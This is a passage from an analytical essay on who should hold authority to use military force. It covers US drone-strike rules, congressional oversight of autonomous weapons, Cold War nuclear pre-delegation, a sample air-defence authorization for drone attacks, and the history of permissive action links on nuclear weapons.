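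The rules probably explain part of this pattern, since the White House refused particular requests, but they cannot explain all of it. Trump had withdrawn most American troops from Somalia just before Biden took office, which left fewer forces to support. A president who wants more strikes is also likely to loosen the rules. An exemption can let commanders strike without central approval, as happened on 20 July. The Pentagon said that Africa Command was defending Somali partner forces and did not need White House permission to do so.

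The evidence on civilian harm is weaker and does not allow a reliable comparison of the four sets of rules. The Obama administration counted 473 strikes outside active war zones from 2009 to 2015 and estimated that they had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants, or about one for every four to seven strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths. Both counts combine several years before the 2013 rules with the years after them. Trump ended the requirement for an annual public count in 2019. That same year, Amnesty International reported that five strikes in Somalia had killed 14 civilians.

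High standards also failed in individual cases. In January 2015, with the near-certainty rule in force, a strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The operators did not know the hostages were there. Requiring approval from Washington can correct a commander's judgement but cannot fill gaps in the intelligence.

These rules also governed few strikes. American forces carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019. At the pace of the 2026 war against Iran, roughly 400 targets a day, they would have carried out that many in less than four hours. Only rules that let commanders choose targets, as those of 2017 and 2025 did, could work at that pace. How safe such rules are depends on how tightly the president limits commanders' choices and whether anyone checks those choices.

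### What Congress can claim

Congress can declare war or refuse to fund one. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have often disputed how far it binds them. Legislators are poorly placed to approve individual strikes, so their practical role is to set general limits, fund the forces and find out what happened.

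Political leaders have mostly asked to be kept informed about autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace these requirements through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The act for fiscal 2024 required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The 2025 act added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous systems. The 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives its own review, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

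Under all three duties, Congress learns of the executive's actions after the fact. It can still question officials and change the next year's law, but a committee might not hear of a waiver until it is a month old and the weapon is already in use.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going further in June 2026. Its text for the fiscal 2027 bill, as described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and fall back on manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near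 misses. The text would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the bill would ban lethal force by AI or autonomous technology without appropriate human judgment. But the Senate Armed Services Committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, and its summary describes the main provision as writing the department's existing review process into law, so the committee was not trying to halt such weapons.

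The target records and the incident repository may be the most useful parts. An investigator who wants to know why a system selected a school as a target needs the data it used, and Congress cannot spot a pattern of near misses if each unit keeps its own records. The requirement for a means of intervention is harder to apply to a drone that loses its communications link. If the law required operators to be able to stop every drone at all times, they could not let one attack after jamming cut its link. The rule would do little in the cases that matter most if it accepted a stop button that works only while the link lasts.

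The Pentagon's operational test office would oversee testing, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The nuclear ban covers only the decision to launch, so AI could still help choose nuclear targets. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that.

The text also leaves open which humans should decide. Much of it came from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and parts came from another by Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. A sergeant who supervises an autonomous weapon might satisfy a requirement for human judgment. Nothing in the provisions as described would require a cabinet member to approve a strike on nuclear-capable bombers. The committee's longer bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has separate sections on oversight of the rules of engagement and on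 notice of sensitive military operations, which bear more directly on who may order what.

None of this was law by early December 2026. The committee had approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026), and the House passed its own version in July by 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate bill stalled. A motion to take it up was withdrawn on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026), and a 50–46 vote failed to bring it to the floor, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026).

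In September POGO expected negotiators from the two chambers to start work on a joint text, possibly using the committee's version as the Senate's position. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists House documents but no compromise text. The AI provisions could therefore still change or be dropped.

US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November from Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project. They plan to consult Congress by the end of December, send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command working by October 2027. Vincent reports that a new unified combatant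 command must be authorised by law. West and Strasiser wrote that if legislation does not come, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Under that sentence, Hegseth can pass on only powers he already has. The powers West and Strasiser planned to discuss with Congress concern buying equipment and running the command much like a military service. They did not propose giving the new commander the right to approve strikes. Some legislators also want such a body, and the Senate committee's bill would provide for a similar one, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

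Even so, a command that buys drones, trains their operators and writes doctrine will influence what those drones do when they lose contact and how much of an attack they can complete alone. If Congress sets no terms, officials will decide both under existing powers. Truman and his successors dismantled civilian custody in much the same way, using authority Congress had already given them.

### A test for reserving a decision

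Political leaders should keep a decision if the other side would probably see it as a choice about the war itself and the leaders have time to judge it properly. Attacking a new country, striking a new class of target, hitting an opponent's nuclear forces, or retaliating for an incident that diplomats are trying to contain would meet the first condition. Whether leaders have enough time depends on the length of the decision window and how often the question comes up.

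Leaders who have no time to decide each case can still set the rule in advance. For example, a minister should settle which aircraft the duty officer may fire on, and after what warnings, rather than reserve each decision to shoot down a crewed aircraft.

Leaders can reserve only as many decisions as they have time to review. Suppose a defence secretary can give one hour a day to targets and needs 15 minutes for each. That allows four decisions a day. If a force proposes 400 targets a day, the secretary can review at most 1 per cent of them, so the reserved classes have to be narrow. They might include foreign embassies, senior political figures and sites linked to nuclear forces. If these classes produce 40 cases a day, leaders should narrow the classes, slow the campaign or appoint more people with political authority to review cases, because otherwise the secretary will start approving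 cases unread.

Someone must also check how targets are assigned to those classes. The file on the girls' school in Minab apparently still described it as part of a military base, so a rule referring every school target to the defence secretary would not have caught it.

Most of the decisions on the earlier list are then fairly easy to assign. The head of government should decide on nuclear release and attacks on nuclear-capable forces, and a second senior official should have to consent unless the other side has set a deadline. Political leaders should also decide whether to retaliate for a lost drone, because that decision can wait for hours or days. The commander on the spot should decide whether to shoot down an intruding drone and should approve most additional targets in a continuing war. Leaders can set the minimum distance that reconnaissance flights must keep from a border and leave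 the daily schedule to others.

Whoever approves a drone raid on nuclear-capable bombers should also approve what the drones do if they lose their link, because that setting determines whether the head of government can still call off the attack after launch. On most other missions, engineers can choose the setting.

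## Delegating authority in advance and setting its limits

Pre-delegation means giving a subordinate permission in advance to use force under stated conditions without asking again. Dwight Eisenhower gave American commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in this way. Historians can now read much of what he approved, although the government still withholds parts of it.

### What Eisenhower approved

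In February 1956 Eisenhower asked the National Security Council to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him. He suggested that the commander would surely use every weapon at hand. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that the United States then had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send the president's nuclear orders to the forces. That April, Eisenhower let air-defence units use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory.

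On 22 May 1957 President Eisenhower approved a broader authorization. It also covered attacks on the United States by sea, attacks by the Soviet Union, China or their allies on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, noted in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that it could not take effect until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions and the State Department and the president had agreed to them. Those steps took more than two years.

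Eisenhower approved instructions for the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air commands in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Commanders could use nuclear weapons on their own authority only if an attack left them no time or means to get a decision from the president. Lay's memo defines an attack as a major assault that immediately threatened the security of the United States or its major forces. The permission lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the president or a successor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* also told the Strategic Air commander to make sure nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

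The evidence for limits on the size of a response is less direct. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, summarises a February 1957 draft under which commanders could use only the weapons they needed, against necessary military targets, and had to report any use immediately. The instructions commanders received may have differed from this draft. But in December 1958 Eisenhower's national security adviser, Gordon Gray, assured him that commanders would respond only with enough force to remove the local threat.

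Eisenhower still had doubts. *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958), written by his son John Eisenhower, records him asking what would happen if a submarine hit an aircraft carrier with two torpedoes. Would the commander decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his ships? Eisenhower also brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937 without starting a war. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, replied that the paper contained only principles and that each commander's instructions would deal with such cases.

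Lay had already found clauses that a commander could read too broadly. One listed a single submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port as an example of an attack. Another let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet bloc, but Lay pointed out that an attacker in the Middle East might not.

The most worrying clause, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, allowed the commander to assume that an attack on the United States had occurred if he tried every means of communication and all of them failed. The censored passages may contain further checks, and the air commander's instructions required proof, through set procedures, that an attack had happened. But under the Atlantic wording, lost communications counted as evidence of war, even though a storm, a broken cable or a saboteur can also cut off a headquarters.

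### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

John F. Kennedy left the instructions in place. In January 1961 his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that if Soviet forces made a large move while the president was out of contact, the local commander could begin a "thermonuclear holocaust" without asking anyone. Two years later Defence Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide on retaliation. McNamara nevertheless recommended updated instructions to Lyndon Johnson in March 1964, and Johnson approved them.

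That September Bundy summarised them for Johnson in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. They covered four emergencies.

| Emergency | What commanders could attack | Duty to contact the president |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would make defence impossible |
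| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would make defence impossible |
| Nuclear attack that has reached the United States | The Soviet Union | Every effort |
| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort that did not endanger the command |

Commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would explode far from cities. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons only against military forces was much less serious. The last row also covered conventional attacks. If Soviet troops had overrun American forces in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the European commander could have used them first.

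Johnson had just told an audience in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him that the claim was inaccurate and could be called deceptive, but Johnson did not correct it.

In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers told him that standing orders code-named Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) shows that the orders applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. Johnson changed them the next day to let commanders make a limited response against the country responsible, and to require them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

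Bundy's 1964 summary mentioned retaliation only against the Soviet Union. Either he left China out or the orders changed afterwards, and the declassified pages do not show which. In either case, a president who relied on that summary would have misunderstood what his commanders might do on his authority.

Later presidents withdrew most or all of this authority. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal delegation apparently ended in 1992, when the commander of North American air defence lost permission to use low-yield weapons under narrow conditions. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told her that officials had come to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made the authority easier to give up. The government has never published a full account, so outsiders cannot be certain that all of it was withdrawn.

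### How far down the authority went

Eisenhower wanted few people to have advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, quotes his remark that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He expected only six or seven senior officers to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The 1957 authorization was broader, allowing sub-delegation where necessary, but only as far down as the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. By late 1958, according to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower did not want even the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe to receive this authority without his specific approval.

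Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave a very different account. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that radio contact across the Pacific often failed, and that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had passed his authority further down to cover the outages. In an interview with Davies, *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War* (2017), he added that the base commander at Kunsan, South Korea, believed he could send his planes off if he thought they were in danger.

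The planes were supposed to circle at a rendezvous and come back unless they received an order to attack. Ellsberg asked what the pilots would do if they heard nothing. The commander thought most of them would return, and then said that if one went ahead, they might as well all go.

Some of this fits the documents. The known instructions from 1959 went to the Atlantic, European and air commanders, but by 1968 the Pacific commander had a set too. According to Burr, that set also specified who would take over the commander's "personal authority" if he was unavailable. If Felt had passed authority to the Seventh Fleet, he would have stayed within the lower limit of the 1957 authorization, although Eisenhower expected to approve such a step himself. No declassified document shows that Felt passed on this authority, and none gives a base commander the right to launch an attack.

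Ellsberg's own accounts also differ. In 1977, according to The Press' *Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’*, he claimed that some officers down to the rank of major had presidential authority to order a nuclear attack. Forty years later he described what the officer at Kunsan believed. His notes might have resolved the difference, but his brother hid them in a rubbish dump, where a tropical storm scattered them in 1971.

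His account is therefore good evidence of how one officer understood his position, but only weak evidence of what any president had permitted. The officer's belief was still dangerous because he had the aircraft and bombs to act on it.

### Cuba, the submarine B-59 and Pakistan

Moscow faced the same problem in Cuba in 1962, where its troops had short-range nuclear weapons and uncertain communications. Ellsberg told Davies that Soviet leaders had delegated authority to local commanders before Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. Soviet documents that emerged after the Cold War suggest that Moscow kept tighter control. In September the defence ministry drafted an order letting General Issa Pliyev, the commander in Cuba, use short-range nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded and he could not reach Moscow, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not sign it. On 22 October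 Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to resist an invasion with everything except the nuclear weapons, and on 27 October he forbade their use without Moscow's approval.

The evidence for oral delegation comes mainly from General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment. He recalled that Nikita Khrushchev had given Pliyev such permission in person that summer. If so, Moscow had withdrawn it in writing by the height of the crisis. But Pliyev's men still had the warheads, and apparently no coded lock prevented their use.

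On the same day, 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the American U-2 with a conventional missile. General Stepan Grechko gave the order without asking Moscow, after failing to reach Pliyev. Although the Kremlin had kept its nuclear weapons under control, it nearly lost control of the crisis because a subordinate used a conventional weapon against a target that was highly significant politically.

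The evidence about the submarine B-59 is mostly recollection. American destroyer crews, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo, were dropping practice depth charges to force it to surface. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard, recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, then helped calm him. Ellsberg went further, saying that the captain and his deputy had both decided to fire and that only Arkhipov's refusal stopped them. Other Soviet submariners doubted that anyone came that close to firing.

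The captains also disagreed later about their orders. Some remembered needing a coded order from Moscow to fire, while others recalled a staff officer telling them they could fire if an attack holed the hull. Whichever memory is right, officers on the same mission had different understandings of when they could use a nuclear weapon.

Pakistan faces a modern version of the dilemma. Its nuclear forces answer to a National Command Authority, and officials say that control is centralised. But in 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 km, intended to stop an Indian armoured advance. With so short a range, the missile has to be near the front, where Indian forces could destroy it or cut it off. Pakistan therefore has a strong reason to delegate authority to use it before the fighting starts. No public document shows that Pakistan has done so, and India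 has to guess because Pakistan keeps its arrangements secret.

### The arguments for and against

The strongest reason for pre-delegation is that an enemy gains much less by killing the leadership if commanders can still retaliate. Pre-delegation can also give the leader more time to decide, because a president who knows that retaliation will follow even after a successful strike on Washington has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

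Feaver and Geers compare pre-delegation with two alternatives. Under the constitutional line of succession, power passes to the vice-president, the Speaker of the House and so on, most of whom know little about nuclear war plans and may be dead or out of reach. Under "devolution", command passes down through the military hierarchy, which is legally doubtful and could leave several people each believing they were in charge. Pre-delegation keeps legal authority with the president, costs almost nothing and can be as narrow as the president wants.

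Advance delegation works only if the commander can act without help. The weapons can't depend on a code held in Washington, because Washington may have been destroyed. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with this power can also issue an unauthorized order that looks genuine to everyone below. Safety then depends on the commander being honest and understanding the limits. General Curtis LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Eisenhower's authorization covered replies to an attack, but LeMay was describing a first strike.

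Keeping a delegation secret prevents it from deterring an enemy, but disclosing its exact terms lets the enemy look for ways around them or imitate the conditions that trigger it. Delegation also moves the pressure to use weapons early from the president to officers in the field. An officer who may lose his missiles within the hour has a reason to decide that the conditions for using them have been met.

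The case for delegating retaliation depends largely on whether the force could survive until contact is restored. If it could, as American missile submarines probably can, delegation adds a great deal of danger for a small gain. The case for delegating the use of defensive weapons is stronger, because they are useless once the attack has landed and do less political damage if an officer fires them by mistake.

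Leaders may still be drawn to pre-delegation when they doubt their communications. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), using wargames with 580 players. Teams acted as the leaders of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. The researchers varied whether a team's nuclear command network had a cyber weakness and whether the team had a cyber weapon that worked against the other side's network.

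Players who knew of a weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but the weakness encouraged pre-delegation and automation. The researchers considered this less dangerous than the effect of having a cyber weapon, because players' confidence in the weapon encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. The games measured what players chose, not whether delegated authority later went wrong. Still, the results suggest that a hacker could loosen a state's control over its weapons just by making its leaders doubt their network.

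### Cyber attacks, intruding drones and lost links

In cyber operations, defending a network and striking back need different rules. A technician can block malicious code without knowing who sent it, and Feaver and Geers point out that system administrators already have that power. In 2008 the Pentagon found hostile code on its networks and traced it to a flash drive plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. It banned flash drives worldwide, although it could not establish for certain who was responsible. It would have needed to know that before retaliating. Even a narrow counterstrike carries risk, since the attacking computer may belong to a hospital whose staff do not know it has been hijacked.

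American presidents have moved authority over cyber operations up and down the chain of command, as they have with drone strikes. Barack Obama's 2012 directive required the president to approve cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. Donald Trump replaced it in 2018 with a memorandum that let the defence secretary approve more of them. The memorandum's text is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how far down the permission extends.

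Authority for air defence starts with self-defence. The standing American rules of engagement give commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or clear hostile intent. A drone swarm diving on an air base abroad would meet that condition. The rules are narrower inside the United States, where a federal statute, section 130i of title 10, lets the defence secretary authorise personnel to disable or destroy drones that threaten certain military sites.

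Pete Hegseth's recent changes mostly concern how quickly bases can get permission to use counter-drone systems. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reports that a memo of 2 October told officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to issue interim or time-limited approvals where tests show low or manageable risk. Anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to a central task force. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has since issued a corrected version.

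The deadline is sensible, since a base that waits months for approval has no defence in the meantime. But the memo, as reported, requires officials to explain refusals and not approvals, so an official who refuses out of caution has more to explain than one who approves carelessly. Civil aircraft use the same airspace, and federal agencies signed an agreement in November to counter unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). Even with the memo and the agreement, someone still has to tell each commander which drones to shoot at.

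A setting that lets a group of attack drones keep flying after jamming cuts their link to the operator is a form of pre-delegation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires systems to finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or to stop or get further instructions from the operator. A drone without a link can't get those instructions, so it has to stop once it reaches either limit.

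Letting software reassign targets within a group of drones resembles sub-delegation. Suppose ten drones set out for ten aircraft, lose contact, and three of them crash. Software could assign the remaining drones to the targets left over. That might be harmless if a person had approved attacking all ten aircraft in any order. But if three of the ten were nuclear-capable bombers and the approver had allowed only one drone for each, reassignment could turn a limited strike into a much larger one. The permission should therefore state whether drones may change targets and how many may attack each one.

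A rule to turn back when no message arrives is safer, but it has to work under pressure. The pilots at Kunsan had orders to return if they heard nothing, and their commander doubted that all of them would. Pressure will not make software break the rule, although a false navigation signal can still send a drone to the wrong place.

### An authorization for the air base

The commander of the air base described earlier, with forty drones approaching, had only two minutes to decide whether to fire, too few to consult the capital. A senior air-defence commander, acting within rules set by political leaders, could give the base commander this permission before the crisis:

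1. You may order fire without asking when radar and one other sensor show five or more uncrewed aircraft flying towards the base, none of them answers the identification signal, and the first will arrive within ten minutes.
2. You may fire only on uncrewed aircraft. You may not fire on an aircraft that could have a person aboard, or on any launch site, vehicle or building.
3. You may fire only within 12 km of the base and on our side of the border.
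4. This permission begins at 06:00 on Monday and ends at 06:00 on Thursday. I may cancel it sooner, and only I may renew it.
5. You may use up to 80 interceptors. You need my permission to use more.
6. If you lose contact with my headquarters, try the landline, the radio and the satellite link. This permission continues until it expires, but it does not grow wider. When contact returns, my orders replace it at once.
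7. You may not pass this permission on. If you are absent or injured, only the deputy named in this order may use it.
8. Report to me within five minutes of the first shot, or as soon as any link works. Keep all sensor data and send a full account within 24 hours.

The order covers the drones overhead and leaves any decision about retaliation to the government. Several of its limits come from the 1959 instructions, including the duty to try every means of contact, but it does not treat silence as evidence of an attack. It also expires after three days, so nobody can inherit it by default, the way Kennedy inherited Eisenhower's instructions.

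The first clause could still lead the base to destroy its own side's drones. Suppose jamming cuts the links to twelve friendly reconnaissance drones, and they turn for home as their operators intended. If the jamming also blocks their replies to the identification signal, the commander sees twelve uncrewed aircraft approaching without responding. Every condition in the clause is met, and he has two minutes to act. The drone unit could reduce the danger by giving the base a return route and time slot for each flight, but an enemy could learn the route and use it.

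The fifth clause fails if the commander loses communications. Firing two interceptors at each of forty drones would use up the limit of 80. If a second wave of forty arrives while the enemy is still jamming, the commander may have plenty of interceptors left but cannot ask for permission to fire them. He can obey and let the drones hit the base, or fire anyway and claim self-defence, in which case the limit did not restrain him.

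Lifting the limit whenever contact fails would solve that problem, but an enemy could then jam the base's communications and send waves of cheap decoys to empty its launchers before the real attack. A compromise would let the commander fire more than 80 interceptors without contact, but only at drones within 4 km. Drones flying at 3 km a minute cover that distance in 80 seconds. Defences that stop ten a minute would stop about 13 of the forty in that time, and roughly 27 would get through. Whoever signs the order has to decide beforehand whether saving interceptors for a later attack is worth that damage.

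## Choosing between a technical lock and an order

The base commander in the last example could fire an eighty-first interceptor and explain himself afterwards, because only an order told him to stop at 80. If engineers had written the same limit into the launchers' software, he could not have fired. A technical lock doesn't depend on people's obedience, but it also stops them when disobeying would be right. American officials faced this choice over their nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s and decided to add a lock to the orders already in force.

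### Why Washington locked its weapons in Europe

By 1960 American nuclear weapons stood ready at allied bases across Europe, some already loaded on allied aircraft. American law required the United States to keep custody of them. Late that year, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured installations from Britain to Turkey and judged that custody largely fictional. At one airfield a foreign pilot sat in an armed aircraft while an 18-year-old American sentry stood alone on the tarmac with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist travelling with the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

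Agnew already knew of a device that might do better. Sandia staff had briefed him that year on a switch that responded only to a particular series of electrical pulses, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an official history by a former Sandia engineer. The staff had intended it as a safety device for demolition charges. Other warheads could carry sensors that prevented arming until they detected the forces of flight, but soldiers put demolition charges in place by hand, so there was no comparably distinctive force to detect. Agnew saw that the same switch could keep any weapon unusable until someone in authority supplied the code.

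A task force led by the retired general Earle Partridge reported in 1961 that American commanders were already under orders not to fire nuclear weapons, or make final preparations to fire them, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, Partridge found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but wanted more protection against the seizure of weapons assigned to allies.

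Jerome Wiesner, John F. Kennedy's science adviser, listed four aims for a lock in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It could stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, or make weapons useless to anyone who seized them. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from unauthorised use. Full protection against seizure would need a weapon that destroyed itself if tampered with, which engineers had not yet developed.

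Wiesner gave Kennedy five options for which nuclear weapons to lock. The narrowest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft that were on alert. On 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The programme cost about $23 million, and Wiesner expected it to take until August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it top priority in March 1963.

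Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, a documentary on the history of weapon safety, presents the lock as a way to ensure that nobody could use these weapons without the president's consent. But Wiesner's memo said that any level of command could hold the code, and that the American officer guarding the weapon could have it if circumstances required. Giving the officer the code would restore the unit's previous readiness. The same lock could therefore support assertive control, with the code in Washington, or delegative control, with the code in the field, and someone still had to choose between them.

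### How the lock works

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes a permissive action link (PAL) as a device that requires a coded input before the weapon's prearming circuits will work. Without the right code, the path to detonation stays incomplete. Once a crew has entered the code, the weapon works as if it had no lock, unless someone locks it again.

Sandia kept PALs separate from the devices that prevent accidents. Stevens explains that a safety switch should hold for as long as possible on the way to the target, while a PAL should open as soon as practical after a proper order so that the weapon is ready.

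| Type | Length of code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later more | Later versions let two people each hold part of the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; crews entered the code with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Crews could enter the code from an aircraft cockpit, relock the weapon and change the code |
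| Category C | 6 digits | Limited the number of wrong codes |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepted several codes, for training, for unlocking chosen groups of weapons or for disabling them |
| Category F | 12 digits | Disabled the weapon after repeated wrong codes |

According to Stein and Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), scientists at the Livermore laboratory did not expect to build a lock that nobody could break, so from 1961 they worked on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone tampered with its lock. By 1964 they had shown that this was possible, and the category D and F locks use the idea. A weapon that has disabled itself has to go back to the factory.

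A limit on wrong codes matters a great deal when the code is short. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, and a person trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in less than 28 hours. If the lock allowed only ten different attempts, for example, the chance of success would be 1 in 1,000. With six digits it would fall to 1 in 100,000, and with twelve to 1 in 100 billion. These odds assume that the code was chosen at random and that the person guessing knows nothing about it.

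The two-person rule protects against someone who knows the code. It requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone approaches a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each can watch the other. The two officers in a Minuteman missile crew must agree that a launch order is genuine and turn their keys together, and a crew in another control centre must do the same. Suppose one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders. If the two officers act independently, the chance that both would do so is one in a million. But they may not act independently, because both may believe the same false message or trust each other enough to take turns sleeping.

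Locks also need upkeep. Minuteman crews change their launch codes every year, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* reports that the work at a launch site can take up to 20 hours and requires extra guards.

### Why the armed services resisted

The armed services feared that a lock would jam or the code would not arrive when they needed the weapon. They also disliked losing control. Stevens reports that Sandia first called the device a "prescribed" action link and that the services insisted on "permissive", a word that suggested the lock let them do something. Some official studies in 1961 concluded that guards and other security measures were enough without new hardware.

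Wiesner replied that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He accepted that a weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive, but pointed out that a unit already needed an order to fire, and the code could be sent the same way. This is a good answer if the unit may fire only on orders, but it does not help a commander who has advance permission to fire when he cannot reach anyone.

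The services had some reason to fear breakdowns. Batteries and chargers for the PAL equipment became unreliable, and Sandia sent engineers to help the troops with the hardware and the procedures. But locks also gave commanders more freedom to move weapons out of their depots in a crisis, because a locked weapon was of little use to a thief and a dispersed one was harder for the enemy to destroy.

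The United States installed PALs slowly. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many short-range nuclear weapons still had none. Stein and Feaver found that in 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

The Navy kept PALs off its weapons at sea for even longer. It argued that no foreign troops had custody of them, that an enemy was unlikely to capture them, and that a submerged submarine might not receive a code. It relied instead on procedures that needed several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. These were reasonable grounds for treating submarines differently from an airfield in Turkey, but the procedures left the ability to launch with the people on board. On the Soviet submarine B-59, restraint had depended on how a few exhausted officers behaved. The Navy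 accepted coded controls in the 1990s, and the launch order for American missile submarines now includes the combination to a safe that holds a key the crew needs.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, alleged in 2004 that the Air Force had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros because it worried more about delay than about unauthorised launch. The House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the military's reply that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

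Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own technical manual. The 1973 version required crews to keep the code switches at zero under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. A crew member unlocked the missiles just by turning a switch. The 1978 version required crews to insert an unlock code first.

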